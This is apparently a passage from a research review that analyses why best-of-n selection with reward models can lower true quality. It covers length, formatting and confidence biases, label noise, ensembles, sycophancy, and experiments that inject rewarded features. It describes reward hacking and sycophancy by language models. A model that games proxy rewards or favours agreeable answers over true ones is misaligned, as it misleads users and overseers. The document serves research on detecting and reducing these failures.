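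Neither method rules out a harder version of the objection, which is that a reward model can't measure quality directly and so should use any available clue, including confidence. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2% of the time, so the odds of being wrong were about 2.6 times as high for a hedged answer. If a scorer must choose between a hedged and an unhedged answer, and exactly one is correct, those odds taken at face value favour the unhedged answer unless the other evidence alone gives the hedged one at least a 73% chance of being correct.

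A matched pair removes this clue, because a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" is evidence about whether an answer is correct only when a language model adds it unprompted, not when an experimenter does. The finding that reward models often choose a direct wrong answer over a hedged correct one therefore shows a strong preference for directness, but not that the preference is too strong for ordinary samples. How strong it should be is hard to say. The figure of 2.6 comes from answers to many different questions, and if models hedge mainly on hard questions, a hedge is weaker evidence about which of several answers to one question is right. Hedging is a weak clue in any case, since 75% of the wrong answers contained no hedge.

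A more direct test is to compare responses that have the same score. If the confident ones have lower average gold reward than the hesitant ones, the reward model rewards confidence too much. If there is no difference, it rewards confidence by about the right amount, and removing the preference would make selection worse. Partial correlation can also test this, with S and V exchanged in the formula.

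### What best-of-n selects

Zhang and colleagues measured how the share of selected responses with a given feature changes with n, which few studies have done. They generated responses with the chat model Llama 3 8B to 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a standard test set, and to another 2,000 prompts. They then selected among the responses with four of their reward models, one trained without biased examples and three trained with them. With the model biased towards both bold type and lists, the share of selected responses containing bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n grew, and the share containing lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. The paper gives the range of n only on the axis of a plot.

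These increases are modest for a reward model that preferred bold type in 83% of matched pairs and lists in 80%. If it had ranked every response with bold type above every response without it, and 42.8% of the responses to each prompt had bold type, 67% of selected responses would have had bold type at n = 2. The share of responses with bold type actually differs between prompts, and selection can't change it on prompts where the language model always or never uses bold type. The small increase still suggests that other differences between responses usually affected the score more than formatting did.

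The reward model trained without biased examples showed no preference for lists in matched pairs, favouring them 51% of the time. Yet best-of-n with this model also selected more lists as n grew. Zhang and colleagues count this as a bias, but it could equally mean that responses with lists tended to be longer or more thorough, and that the model rewarded those qualities rather than the lists themselves.

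The experiment shows that best-of-n selects more formatting, and the effect is usually stronger when the training data contain more of the bias. It does not show that quality fell, because gold reward was not measured as n grew.

For length, the correlations among responses to the same prompt allow a prediction. If length and score are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the selected response is longer than average by ρ times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. At n = 64 that maximum is about 2.34:

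| Reward model | Correlation with length | Extra length at n = 64, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT reward model, 2023 | 0.72 | 1.7 |
| DeBERTa, open-ended prompts | 0.17 | 0.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B, open-ended prompts | 0.13 | 0.3 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, open-ended prompts | −0.06 | −0.1 |

Best-of-64 would usually select one of the longest responses with the 2023 model, but would barely change the typical length with the newer ones. Excess length is therefore a much more plausible cause of falling gold reward for older reward models, unless the newer ones give a large bonus to a few very long responses, which might not show up in an average correlation.

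Whether the extra length does harm is a separate matter, and Singhal and colleagues come closest to testing it directly. They sampled eight responses to each prompt and kept the longest, which is best-of-8 with length as the entire proxy score. A panel of simulated judges, built from OpenAI's models, then compared the longest response with an ordinary one:

| Data set | Average length, ordinary | Average length, longest of 8 | Judges preferred the longest |
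|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT questions | 100 tokens | 141 tokens | 48% |
| Technical questions | 203 tokens | 249 tokens | 57% |
| Conversations | 59 tokens | 117 tokens | 52% |

Only the 57% result differs significantly from an even split, and it favours the longer response. Choosing purely by length therefore did no measurable harm at n = 8, even where it doubled the length. The judges may favour long answers, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. A test at a single value of n also can't show whether quality peaks and then falls as n increases.

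## Experiments that add or remove noise and bias

To show that a reward model's errors make gold reward fall, an experimenter has to change those errors and measure the effect on the gold reward curve. Measuring which features raise the model's scores isn't enough. If noise causes the decline, adding noise should make the decline worse, and averaging the scores of several independently trained reward models should remove it. If bias towards a feature causes the decline, stopping that feature from affecting the score should remove it.

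### What averaging can reveal

Averaging is a less direct test of noise than it seems. Split the error that reward model j makes on a response into a part C that all the models share and a part Iⱼ that is specific to one training run. The average score of k models then has the error

C + (I₁ + … + Iₖ)/k

If the specific parts are independent, averaging divides their variance by k and leaves C unchanged. But a specific error can still look systematic. For example, one training run may produce a model that overrates padding while another run on the same data does not.

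The earlier padding example shows the consequence. Weak responses score 1, good ones score 2, and padded ones score 3 only because of a 3-point bonus. Suppose that some of five reward models give the bonus and the others don't:

| Models that give the bonus | Mean score of padded responses | Gold reward at large n, using the mean | Gold reward at large n, using the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
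| 1 of 5 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 of 5 | 2.4 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 3.0 | −1 | −1 |

When three of the five models are biased, averaging all five removes the decline completely, even though a systematic bias caused it. A decline that disappears under averaging therefore came from errors that differ between training runs, but those errors may still be biases.

Averaging also improves selection when there is no decline to remove. In the earlier example with normal noise, gold reward and error both had variance 1. Averaging five models with independent errors cuts the error variance to 0.2 and raises the winner's gold reward by 29% at every n. So a better final result isn't enough evidence that averaging removed a decline, and the experimenter has to check whether the curve turns down.

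Heavy-tailed errors complicate the test further, because averaging models would make gold reward start to fall at a larger n but wouldn't prevent the decline. If each model's error follows a Student-t distribution with ν = 3, averaging five models makes very large errors about 25 times rarer, but the tail keeps its shape.

### Adding wrong labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran the experiment closest to a test of added noise. They used open models and followed the design of the 2022 experiment. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences supplied the gold reward, and the proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model wrote up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They trained the proxies on 46,000 comparisons, once with correct labels and once with 25%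 of the labels reversed.

For each condition they trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds. They then selected responses by a single model's score, by the mean of the five, by the lowest of the five, or by the mean minus half the variance among the five. With 44-million-parameter proxies, they found:

| Selection by | Correct labels | 25% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
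| A single model | Decline hard to detect | Decline |
| Mean of five | No decline | Decline |
| Lowest of five | No decline | No decline |
| Mean minus half the variance | No decline | No decline |

The first row is the best evidence that label noise matters. Coste and colleagues added wrong labels to their reproduction of the 2022 results because they had trouble seeing a decline without them, even at n = 12,500. All three ways of combining scores also gave better final gold reward than the average single model, by about 30% with correct labels and up to about 75% with wrong ones. As the calculation above shows, averaging could produce a 30% gain without removing any decline.

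However, wrong labels differ from noise in the finished scorer. Random labeling mistakes partly cancel over a large dataset, but they reduce the information in each comparison. If a fraction p of labels is wrong, the signal is multiplied by 1 − 2p, and as a rule of thumb it takes 1/(1 − 2p)² times as much data to compensate, or four times as much when 25% of labels are wrong. The 46,000 noisy comparisons were therefore roughly equivalent to 11,500 clean ones, and in the 2022 experiment, less data had already produced a larger fall in gold reward. This explanation is consistent with Aouad and colleagues' finding that peak gold reward keeps rising with more data when a third of the labels are wrong.

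Adding noise to the labels may also add bias to a reward model's scores. A cue like length is present in every comparison, so a model can learn it despite many wrong labels. Whether a particular fact is right matters in only a few comparisons, so a few wrong labels can keep the model from learning it. Label noise could therefore make the model rely more on easy features. Coste and colleagues didn't test this. To separate the explanations, one could train a second set of models on a quarter of the data with correct labels, then compare the two sets' gold curves and their preferences for length and formatting.

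With wrong labels, gold reward still declined when the mean score of the five models was used to select responses, which suggests that the models shared errors. All five started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same wrong labels, so a mislabelled comparison pushed them all in the same direction. Gold reward did not decline when the lowest of the five scores was used, so for most of the harmful responses, at least one model must have given a score that was not inflated. This pattern could come from errors shared by most but not all of the models, as when four of the five give the bonus in the padding table, or from very large errors by a single model.

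The practical difference between the mean and the safer rules was small. At n = 12,500, the response selected by the mean beat the one selected by a single model on 57.8% of prompts, compared with 58.3% for the lowest score and 58.2% for the variance penalty. Chance in training also affected whether the gold curve declined. It did for some of the individual models, but not for the one that did worst on held-out comparisons.

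### Errors that every model shares

Reward models that start from the same pretrained network can inherit the same mistakes, so a better test of averaging varies the pretraining too. *Helping or Herding?* pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and turned each copy into five reward models. Two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time.

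They then compared averages of five reward models with single models, using n up to 64 for summaries of Reddit posts and up to 32 for chat. A larger reward model judged the responses. With the largest proxies on the summaries, the response chosen by a single model beat an ordinary response 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models that shared their pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with separate pretraining raised it to 90%. A good part of a single model's error is therefore specific to its training history, and comparing only models that share a pretrained network would underestimate that part.

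This comparison hardly involves the decline in gold reward. Best-of-64 moves the responses by only 3.2 nats, and the study's clear falls in gold reward came from reinforcement learning, which moved them much further. Under reinforcement learning, falls were most common with single reward models and least common with averages of separately pretrained ones, where they appeared only with the smallest reward models.

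Some errors remained under every kind of averaging. After reinforcement learning against the average of five chat reward models, about half of the responses used a particular list format, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the training data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward models scored factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and omitted numbers. Training against individual reward models produced much the same changes, so the models all gave higher rewards for these features.

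The paper's explanation is that separately trained models disagree near the kind of data they have seen but extrapolate in the same way beyond it. If all five have learned that a somewhat longer summary is better, all five will give a very long one a high score, and their agreement makes the score look reliable. A preference that survives averaging across different pretraining seeds, fine-tuning seeds and data orders must come from something the runs have in common, such as the comparisons, so it is hard to call it random error.

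An experiment can miss a bias if the gold reward shares it. The larger reward model used as judge was trained on the same comparisons. A second judge, a general language model with no exposure to them, rated responses as worse after reinforcement learning in more cases.

### Asking for truthful answers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tried to remove one bias, sycophancy, while keeping the same reward model. Sycophancy is a preference for responses that agree with the user over responses that are true. They took the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2 and began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. They then ran best-of-n with and without this exchange, for n from 1 to 32, on responses from an earlier Claude model.

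The original reward model consistently selected more sycophantic responses than the prompted version did. Yet sycophancy did not grow with n as a simple account of the bias would predict. Best-of-n with the original model made two of the three measured kinds of sycophancy less common: agreeing with a wrong answer that the user suggests and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The model also rewarded other qualities, which apparently outweighed sycophancy.

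In a harder test, with n up to 4,096, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, told the language model to agree with them convincingly, and counted how often the selected response corrected the user. Selection with the original reward model made responses more truthful, and selection with the prompted version made them somewhat more so, but an ideal scorer that always prefers the truth did far better than either. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the responses selected by the original model at n = 4,096 were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for the ideal scorer. The ideal scorer fails only when the sample contains no truthful response, so for roughly half of these misconceptions, the sample contained a truthful response that the original model did not select.

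This is good evidence that the bias reduces truthfulness at large n. It is weaker evidence about the decline, because truthfulness under the original reward model was rising. Asking for truthful answers also changes the reward model's whole input, so it may have affected preferences other than the one for agreement.

### Correcting for length

Length is easier to correct for because anyone can measure it exactly. Lamparth and colleagues applied two published corrections to the five reward models whose length preferences appeared in the previous section. The first fits a smooth curve of score against length across many prompts and subtracts it from the scores. The second, from Fein and colleagues, finds a direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long from short responses to the same prompt, and removes that direction. A 1-billion-parameter language model wrote 64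 responses to each of 512 open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval and 807 school maths problems from GSM8K.

With the fitted curve, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when pooled over all the AlpacaEval responses, which is the usual measure of success. Among responses to the same prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

The way the curve is fitted explains both results. The curve follows the pooled trend across prompts, whose slope, p, is larger than the slope among responses to one prompt, w, as the correlations in the previous section suggested. Subtracting the pooled trend leaves a slope of w − p within each prompt. If p is more than twice w, this remaining slope is steeper than the original and has the opposite sign. Three of the reward models did change from favouring longer responses to favouring shorter ones.

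Shinoda and colleagues tested the same type of correction on FsfairX with RM-Bench response pairs. Accuracy rose from 50% to 80% when the worse response had the more elaborate style, but fell from 88% to 60% when the better response did. Overall accuracy stayed at 71%, so the correction had mostly reversed the bias.

The effects on what best-of-64 selected were mixed. The win rates below compare responses selected with and without the correction, as judged by a language model whose verdicts are adjusted for length:

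| Reward model | Win rate, fitted curve | Win rate, removed direction | Maths accuracy, uncorrected | Maths accuracy, fitted curve | Maths accuracy, removed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4% | 54.4% | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 48.7% | 46.2% | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 50.1% | 51.5% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 48.2% | 51.7% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
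| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

Correcting AllenAI-Llama-8B with the fitted curve caused the largest loss, 3.6 percentage points of maths accuracy, or 29 of the 807 problems. The model had almost no length preference on maths problems before the correction (a correlation of 0.03), and the correction raised the correlation to 0.15.

DeBERTa's results are the most informative because it was the only model with a sizeable length preference on maths problems, a correlation of 0.30. Both corrections brought that correlation to within 0.02 of zero, but removing a direction, as Fein and colleagues did, raised accuracy by 3.6 points, while the fitted curve lowered it by half a point. If the length preference had caused DeBERTa's wrong selections, both corrections should have helped. The removed direction probably carried something else that caused wrong selections,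 or the fitted curve did damage that cancelled its benefit.

This kind of damage is a general problem for removal experiments. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trains reward models with an adjustable penalty on bias and finds that too strong a penalty nearly eliminates the measured bias but greatly reduces their accuracy. *CoLD* (2025) studies models that score each step of a mathematical solution. It reports that a plain length penalty shortens solutions without making them correct more often, and suggests that the penalty discards useful steps along with redundant ones. If gold reward doesn't improve after a correction, the feature may have been harmless, or the correction may have removed information about quality.

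Lamparth and colleagues report best-of-n results only for n = 64. Comparing corrected with uncorrected selection at a single value of n can't show whether the uncorrected gold reward curve had a peak, or whether a correction moved it.

### When one bias replaces another

Removing one feature can also give another more influence. Suppose a reward model adds up quality, length and confidence:

S = V + L + C

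Suppose the score used for selection is S = V + L + C, where V is quality, L is a length bonus and C is a confidence bonus. Each has variance 1, and V is independent of the other two. Hedging makes a response longer and less confident, so suppose L and C have a correlation of −0.5. If all three are jointly normal, the response selected at n = 64 has a gold reward of 1.7 and is 0.8 standard deviations more confident than average. Removing the length bonus, so that S = V + C, leaves gold reward at 1.7 but doubles confidence to 1.7 standard deviations above average. The two bonuses had partly offset each other, because a long, hedged response gained from one and lost from the other.

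With a stronger correlation of −0.8, removing the length bonus lowers gold reward from 2.0 to 1.7. Perfectly removing a real bias would then make selection worse, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the bias was harmless.

Lamparth and colleagues saw something like this in reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against one of the Skywork reward models and subtracted a penalty for each token in the response. They used three penalty strengths, with four training runs at each:

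| Length penalty per 100 tokens | Average length in tokens | Average stated confidence | Accuracy on TriviaQA | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 188 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 170 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.62 |

TriviaQA asks factual questions that the model answers in its own words, and MMLU is multiple-choice. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model became more confident and more often wrong on TriviaQA. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. The estimate of 0.41 is uncertain (95% interval 0.29 to 0.52), but even the top of that range is below the result without the penalty.

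Their explanation is that hedges add words and reward models already score them lower, so with the penalty, dropping them raised the reward in two ways. That is plausible, since these reward models give much higher scores to direct answers. But they did not check whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence after training, and a rise from 0.80 to 0.84 in stated confidence seems small compared with the loss of accuracy. Pressure to be brief may have hurt factual recall in some other way.

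They also prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't settle such questions, even with access to the true reward. They construct four language models that share the same reward model, correction and benchmark results. The correction works with one language model but lowers true reward with another, because its effect depends on how the features occur together in each model's own responses. None of the 30 published studies of bias correction they reviewed reported enough to show that its correction had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere or overcorrecting. For best-of-n, researchers can check this with little effort by sampling from the language model in question and measuring gold reward and several features among the selected responses before and after the correction.

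### Adding a known bias

Adding a bias avoids most of these difficulties, because the experimenter knows exactly what has changed. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) used one language model to judge quality and a second to detect a chosen feature. The training score was the judge's score, plus 0.5 if the feature was present. The four features tested were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the response itself, and a particular layout. They used two sets of tasks, one on following instructions and one on health questions, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model separately for each of the eight combinations of feature and task set.

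In six of the eight runs, the total score kept rising while the quality score levelled off or fell. On a separate health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. The bonus was the only difference between the two training runs, so rewarding a feature can be enough to turn an improvement into a loss.

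The model never exploited the bonus in the other two runs, which rewarded blessings on the instruction tasks and the special layout on the health questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model so rarely wrote such responses in those settings that training had little to reinforce, and that longer training might have changed the result. The time until exploitation began varied widely. The model started exploiting blessings after 68 training steps on the health questions, where good early responses were about as likely to contain them as bad ones. Self-praise was more common in the bad early responses, and the model took more than 450 steps to start exploiting it on both sets of tasks.

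Rarity should matter even more for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning, because best-of-n always draws from an unchanged model. Reinforcement learning can gradually make a rare feature more common until the model produces it all the time.

### The missing experiment

To test the feature explanation directly, one would take a reward model whose gold curve peaks and then falls, neutralise one feature, and measure gold reward over the same range of n to see whether the fall disappears. None of these experiments does that, and a brief literature search found no others that do. Lamparth and colleagues corrected for length at a single n. Sharma and colleagues covered a wide range of n but had no decline to remove. Zhang and colleagues, in the formatting experiments described earlier, varied both the bias and n but did not measure gold reward.

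The closest thing to a test that varies bias by degrees comes from reinforcement learning. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes four training runs that differ only in how much of a length correction the reward includes. Without the correction, the reward favoured short responses. Response length changed by −35% with no correction, by −4% and +13% as the correction increased, and by +34% with the full correction. The fully corrected run had the best accuracy on held-out problems for most of training. Removing a length bias can therefore improve accuracy, but these runs don't show how gold reward changes with n.

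A researcher who already has a large pool of responses to each prompt, with both proxy scores and gold rewards, can run the missing experiment by changing the pool instead of the reward model. In the padding example, gold reward at n = 100 is −0.27. Deleting the 1% of responses that are padded and recomputing the curve raises it to almost exactly 1, while deleting a random 1% leaves it unchanged. For a feature like length, the researcher would keep only responses within a narrow range of lengths. If that range contains a tenth of the pool, reaching n = 1,000 takes at least 10,000 responses per prompt.

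If the decline disappeared, length or something correlated with it would be responsible. Deleting long responses also deletes most of the heavily formatted ones, so separating the effects of length and formatting would still require pairs of responses rewritten to differ in only one feature.

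## Where falling gold reward has been measured, and how reliably

The most useful measurements for ordinary reward models come from large pools of responses that a program has marked right or wrong. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built one such pool for *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They took prompts from five benchmarks covering general knowledge, maths, science, coding and following instructions, and drew 32 responses to each prompt from one of four language models. Each benchmark's checker, such as a set of unit tests, marked the responses. They discarded most prompts where under 10% or over 90% of responses were right, which left about 512 prompts per benchmark.

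### An audit of 13 reward models

Gui and colleagues audited these pools with 13 reward models, which gives 65 combinations of model and benchmark. For each combination they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses to a prompt, the top eighth, with the average accuracy of all 32. The top eighth was less accurate than average in only six combinations, all of them on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems:

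| Reward model | Pairs in which the correct program scores higher | Top eighth minus average, in points | n at peak | Fall from peak to n = 32, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

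Of the 65, only Eurus-7B has a statistically clear decline, meaning a peak above n = 1 followed by a drop larger than sampling error (95% interval 1.8 to 10.0 points). Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B are harmful from the start. To guard against chance results, Gui and colleagues chose the best n on half of the prompts and measured the benefit of that n on the other half. The benefit held up for these four models after correction for the number of combinations tested, but not for Skywork-Llama-8B or InternLM2-1.8B.

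Independent noise can't explain the three cases that are harmful from the start, because it never takes gold reward below its starting level, however heavy its tails. It probably can't explain the Eurus-7B result either. Eurus-7B scores the correct program higher in 53.7% of pairs, and the formula for going from one draw to two then limits the rise in accuracy at n = 2 to less than 2 points. A later fall of 5.9 points would leave accuracy about 4 points below where it started.

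Noise that varies more at some quality levels than at others can push gold reward below its starting level, but it does not easily explain a fall that begins at n = 2. Suppose that the errors on correct and incorrect programs are both symmetric around zero. The score gap between a correct and an incorrect program is then symmetric around a positive number, so the correct program scores higher at least half the time, and drawing a second sample can't lower the average gold reward. Starling-7B scored the correct program higher in only 38.7% of pairs, so its errors must favor incorrect programs on average or be strongly skewed.

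The failing models also had low pairwise accuracy. This ordinary measure predicted which combinations would benefit from a lower n about as well as the accuracy of the top eighth did. The audit therefore contains no example of a reward model that ranks typical pairs well and fails only among its highest scores. That case would be more worrying, but pools of 32 would rarely reveal it.

### What might cause the falls on code

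A bias toward length is the obvious possible cause. The collection includes a scorer that rates responses by verbosity alone, and Frick and colleagues found that it ranked the correct program higher in only 31% of pairs. Longer answers to these coding problems are usually the wrong ones, so even a modest bias toward length would lower accuracy. On the other four benchmarks, the same scorer was close to chance, at 48% to 52%.

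On all five benchmarks, the eighth of answers that the length-based scorer ranked highest was less accurate than average. On maths, for example, the longer of two answers was right as often as the shorter one, yet the longest answers were worse than average, as one would expect if length helps up to a point and then hurts. Lowering n with this scorer gave a statistically clear benefit on maths, general knowledge and coding, so selecting on one identifiable feature can reduce correctness on real responses.

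For the six learned reward models, the evidence about the cause is circumstantial. Gui and colleagues say that the features of the highest-scoring wrong programs described earlier, such as extra length, don't identify a cause. Four of the models already do harm at n = 2, so a sharper test could use existing pairs of correct and incorrect programs of nearly equal length. If the reward model still prefers the incorrect program, length is not the reason.

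The falls also depend on which language model wrote the programs. The top eighth of responses chosen by Eurus-7B was 13.0 points more accurate than average when Llama-3-8B wrote them, but 12.7 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku did. With Claude 3 Haiku, accuracy also fell by 17.8 points from its peak to n = 32. For each of the other five reward models, too, the top eighth was better than average with some language models and worse with others. Wrong answers from some language models seem to contain much more of whatever these reward models overrate on code than wrong answers from others.

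The audit excluded very easy and very hard prompts, where selection makes little difference, so the same models would probably show smaller average changes on the full benchmark. The reward models and language models all date from 2024 or earlier. Frick and colleagues had already plotted falling curves for many reward models on MBPP+, so the audit is a closer look at a known result, not an independent replication.

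### One reward model, four kinds of input

Gui and colleagues also ran their own experiment with much larger pools. The language model Qwen2.5-7B wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition maths problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 school maths problems (GSM8K). Four reward models each scored every answer twice, once normally and once with only the answer as input, giving 16 combinations of reward model, problem set and input.

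In 13 of the 16 cases, measured accuracy peaked at some n below 256 and then fell. Twelve of these drops were about 1 point or less and within sampling error. The exception was Tulu-3 8B on MATH-500 with only the answer as input, where accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6.0 points.

Removing the question seems a natural explanation, since a scorer can hardly judge an answer to an unknown problem. But the answer-only input had a second peculiarity. It presented the answer as a message from the user, whereas the reward model normally sees a user's question followed by an assistant's reply. Gui and colleagues separated the two changes by keeping the normal layout and replacing the question, either with the words "[Question omitted]" or with a question from another problem:

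| Input to Tulu-3 8B | Correct answer scores higher | Top 1% minus average, in points | n at peak | Fall by n = 256, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 |
| Question omitted | 69.8% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 |
| Wrong question | 61.3% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 |
| Answer only, as a user message | 58.1% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 |

Only the last fall exceeds sampling error, so a missing question is not enough to cause it, and the unfamiliar layout may matter more. The controls don't show how, because no condition changed only the layout.

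The top 1% of answers was less accurate than average, which again rules out independent noise. A preference for long answers is also an unlikely cause, because the top-scoring answers were slightly shorter than the rest and contained fewer equations. They were also 2.6 percentage points less likely to have the final answer in a box, where the grader looks for it. Missing boxes could account for up to 2.6 points of the top 1%'s 3.1-point shortfall in accuracy.

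### Format failures in a steeper fall

The same worry applies much more strongly to the steepest recent curves. *From Curiosity to Caution* proposes a way to penalise unusual responses. Its baseline is plain best-of-n, in which OASST, an open reward model, chooses among up to 512 responses from Llama-3.2-3B. With this baseline, accuracy fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% on GSM8K, from 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

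The last figure is suspiciously low, because many BigBench-Hard questions offer a handful of options and random guessing would score far above 1.7%. A reward model that merely preferred bad reasoning would be unlikely to produce such a low score, but one that preferred responses without a recognisable final answer easily could. The paper directly supports this second explanation. It reports that top-scoring responses often ignored the required answer format, and that on easier problems most responses contained the correct answer, although some were formatted wrongly.

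Real mistakes also contributed. In one of the paper's examples, the response that OASST ranked first out of 1,000 made an error about how much laundry one person does and left out the required marker before its final answer. Regrading the selected responses with a more lenient answer extractor would show how much of each fall comes from format. A missing marker isn't evidence that the reward model favours wrong reasoning, though the distinction matters less to someone whose software needs the format.

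The two sets of experiments share one reward model, a Skywork model with 1 billion parameters. With responses from Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, gold reward rose and then fell by n = 512. When Gui and colleagues tested the same reward model on GSM8K, gold reward fell by 0.7 points by n = 256, which was within sampling error. The experiments used different language models, answer formats and ranges of n, any of which could account for the difference in results.

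### Maths and programming at very large n

Yano and colleagues went furthest, with 10,000 responses to each problem. The rising averages described earlier conceal a group of problems, which they label as showing reward hacking, where accuracy fell:

| Reward model | Problems | n = 32 | n = 1,024 | n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen3-8B | All | 33.5% | 37.9% | 39.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-8B | Labelled as reward hacking | 15.7% | 15.3% | 4.9% |
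| AllenAI-Llama-8B | All | 31.5% | 33.7% | 34.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | Labelled as reward hacking | 19.0% | 16.4% | 5.7% |

Yano and colleagues also tested a rule that stops sampling when it predicts that more draws will do harm. With the AllenAI model at n = 8,192, this rule raised accuracy by 5.9 points on the labelled problems and by 0.7 points overall. The labelled problems must therefore make up at least 11% of the total, unless stopping early also helped on the other problems.

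The steep final drop is less reliable than it looks. When n approaches the size of the pool, most samples contain the same top-scoring response. In a pool of 10,000, that response turns up in 56% of samples of 8,192 if the sampling allows repeats, and in 82% if it doesn't. The end of each problem's curve therefore depends largely on whether one particular response is correct. If it happens to be wrong, the curve falls sharply, even if a fresh pool of 10,000 would have produced a correct winner. Averaging over all 2,878 combinations of problem and language model evens out this luck, but averaging only over problems whose curves fell does not, because bad luck can be the reason a problem's curve fell.

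### Robot actions with errors added on purpose

In a recent robotics experiment, the researchers knew exactly what was wrong with the scorer because they had introduced the errors themselves. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot-control model that proposed up to 75 short action sequences at each decision. A physics simulator predicted the result of each sequence and scored it for progress and safety, and the simulated robot carried out the highest-scoring one. The researchers added errors only to the predictions, in three versions. One added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects, and the other two made the predicted arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands.

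| Scorer at n = 75 | Tasks completed safely | Episodes with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (n = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Accurate simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Random position noise | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% |

Random noise cancelled almost all of the benefit of selection but did not make the robot worse than it was without selection. The two systematic arm errors left more of the benefit. This does not show that noise is more harmful than bias in general, because the noise was far larger, inflating the winner's score by 0.17 on average, compared with about 0.006 for each arm error.

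Khattar and colleagues report falls in groups of tasks that they acknowledge picking after seeing the results. In one case, the handover of a soda can under position noise, completion dropped from 50% (five of ten attempts) at n = 5 to 10% (one of ten) at n = 75. If the true rates were equal, a drop at least that large would occur about 7% of the time, and there were 180 combinations of task and error to choose from.

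A stronger case comes from five tasks near simulated human hands, using the arm that responds too strongly. Safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and from 77% to 64% in a comparison with more repetitions. But the scorer's average prediction also fell over that range, so this isn't a clean example of gold reward falling while the proxy score rises.

Their most controlled evidence concerns individual decisions. They reused saved sets of 75 proposals and selected from the first 5, 10 and so on, always excluding proposals that the noisy simulator predicted to be unsafe. The selected proposal was actually unsafe in 95 decisions at n = 5 and in 161 at n = 75. Part of that increase may come from the way they counted, because they left out decisions where no proposal looked safe. There were 268 of these at n = 5 and none at n = 75.

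### What the gold measure can miss

All of these results depend on the quantity that stands in for the truth. When that quantity comes from another model, it may share the proxy's mistakes and so hide a decline. In the earlier example with 1% of responses padded, suppose that an experimenter measures quality with a larger model that overrates padding too, by 2 points instead of the proxy's 3:

| n | 1 | 8 | 45 | 100 | 300 |
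|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality of selected response | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.27 | −0.27 | −0.90 |
| Quality according to the larger model | 0.30 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Measured quality never falls, although true quality peaks at n = 8 and is far below its starting level by n = 300. If the larger model overrated padding by only 1 point, measured quality would still fall, but it would level off at 0 instead of −1. This limits what we can learn from experiments like the 2022 one, where the proxies were trained on the gold model's labels. In that experiment, any preference that a proxy copied correctly from the gold model counted as quality, whether or not people share it.

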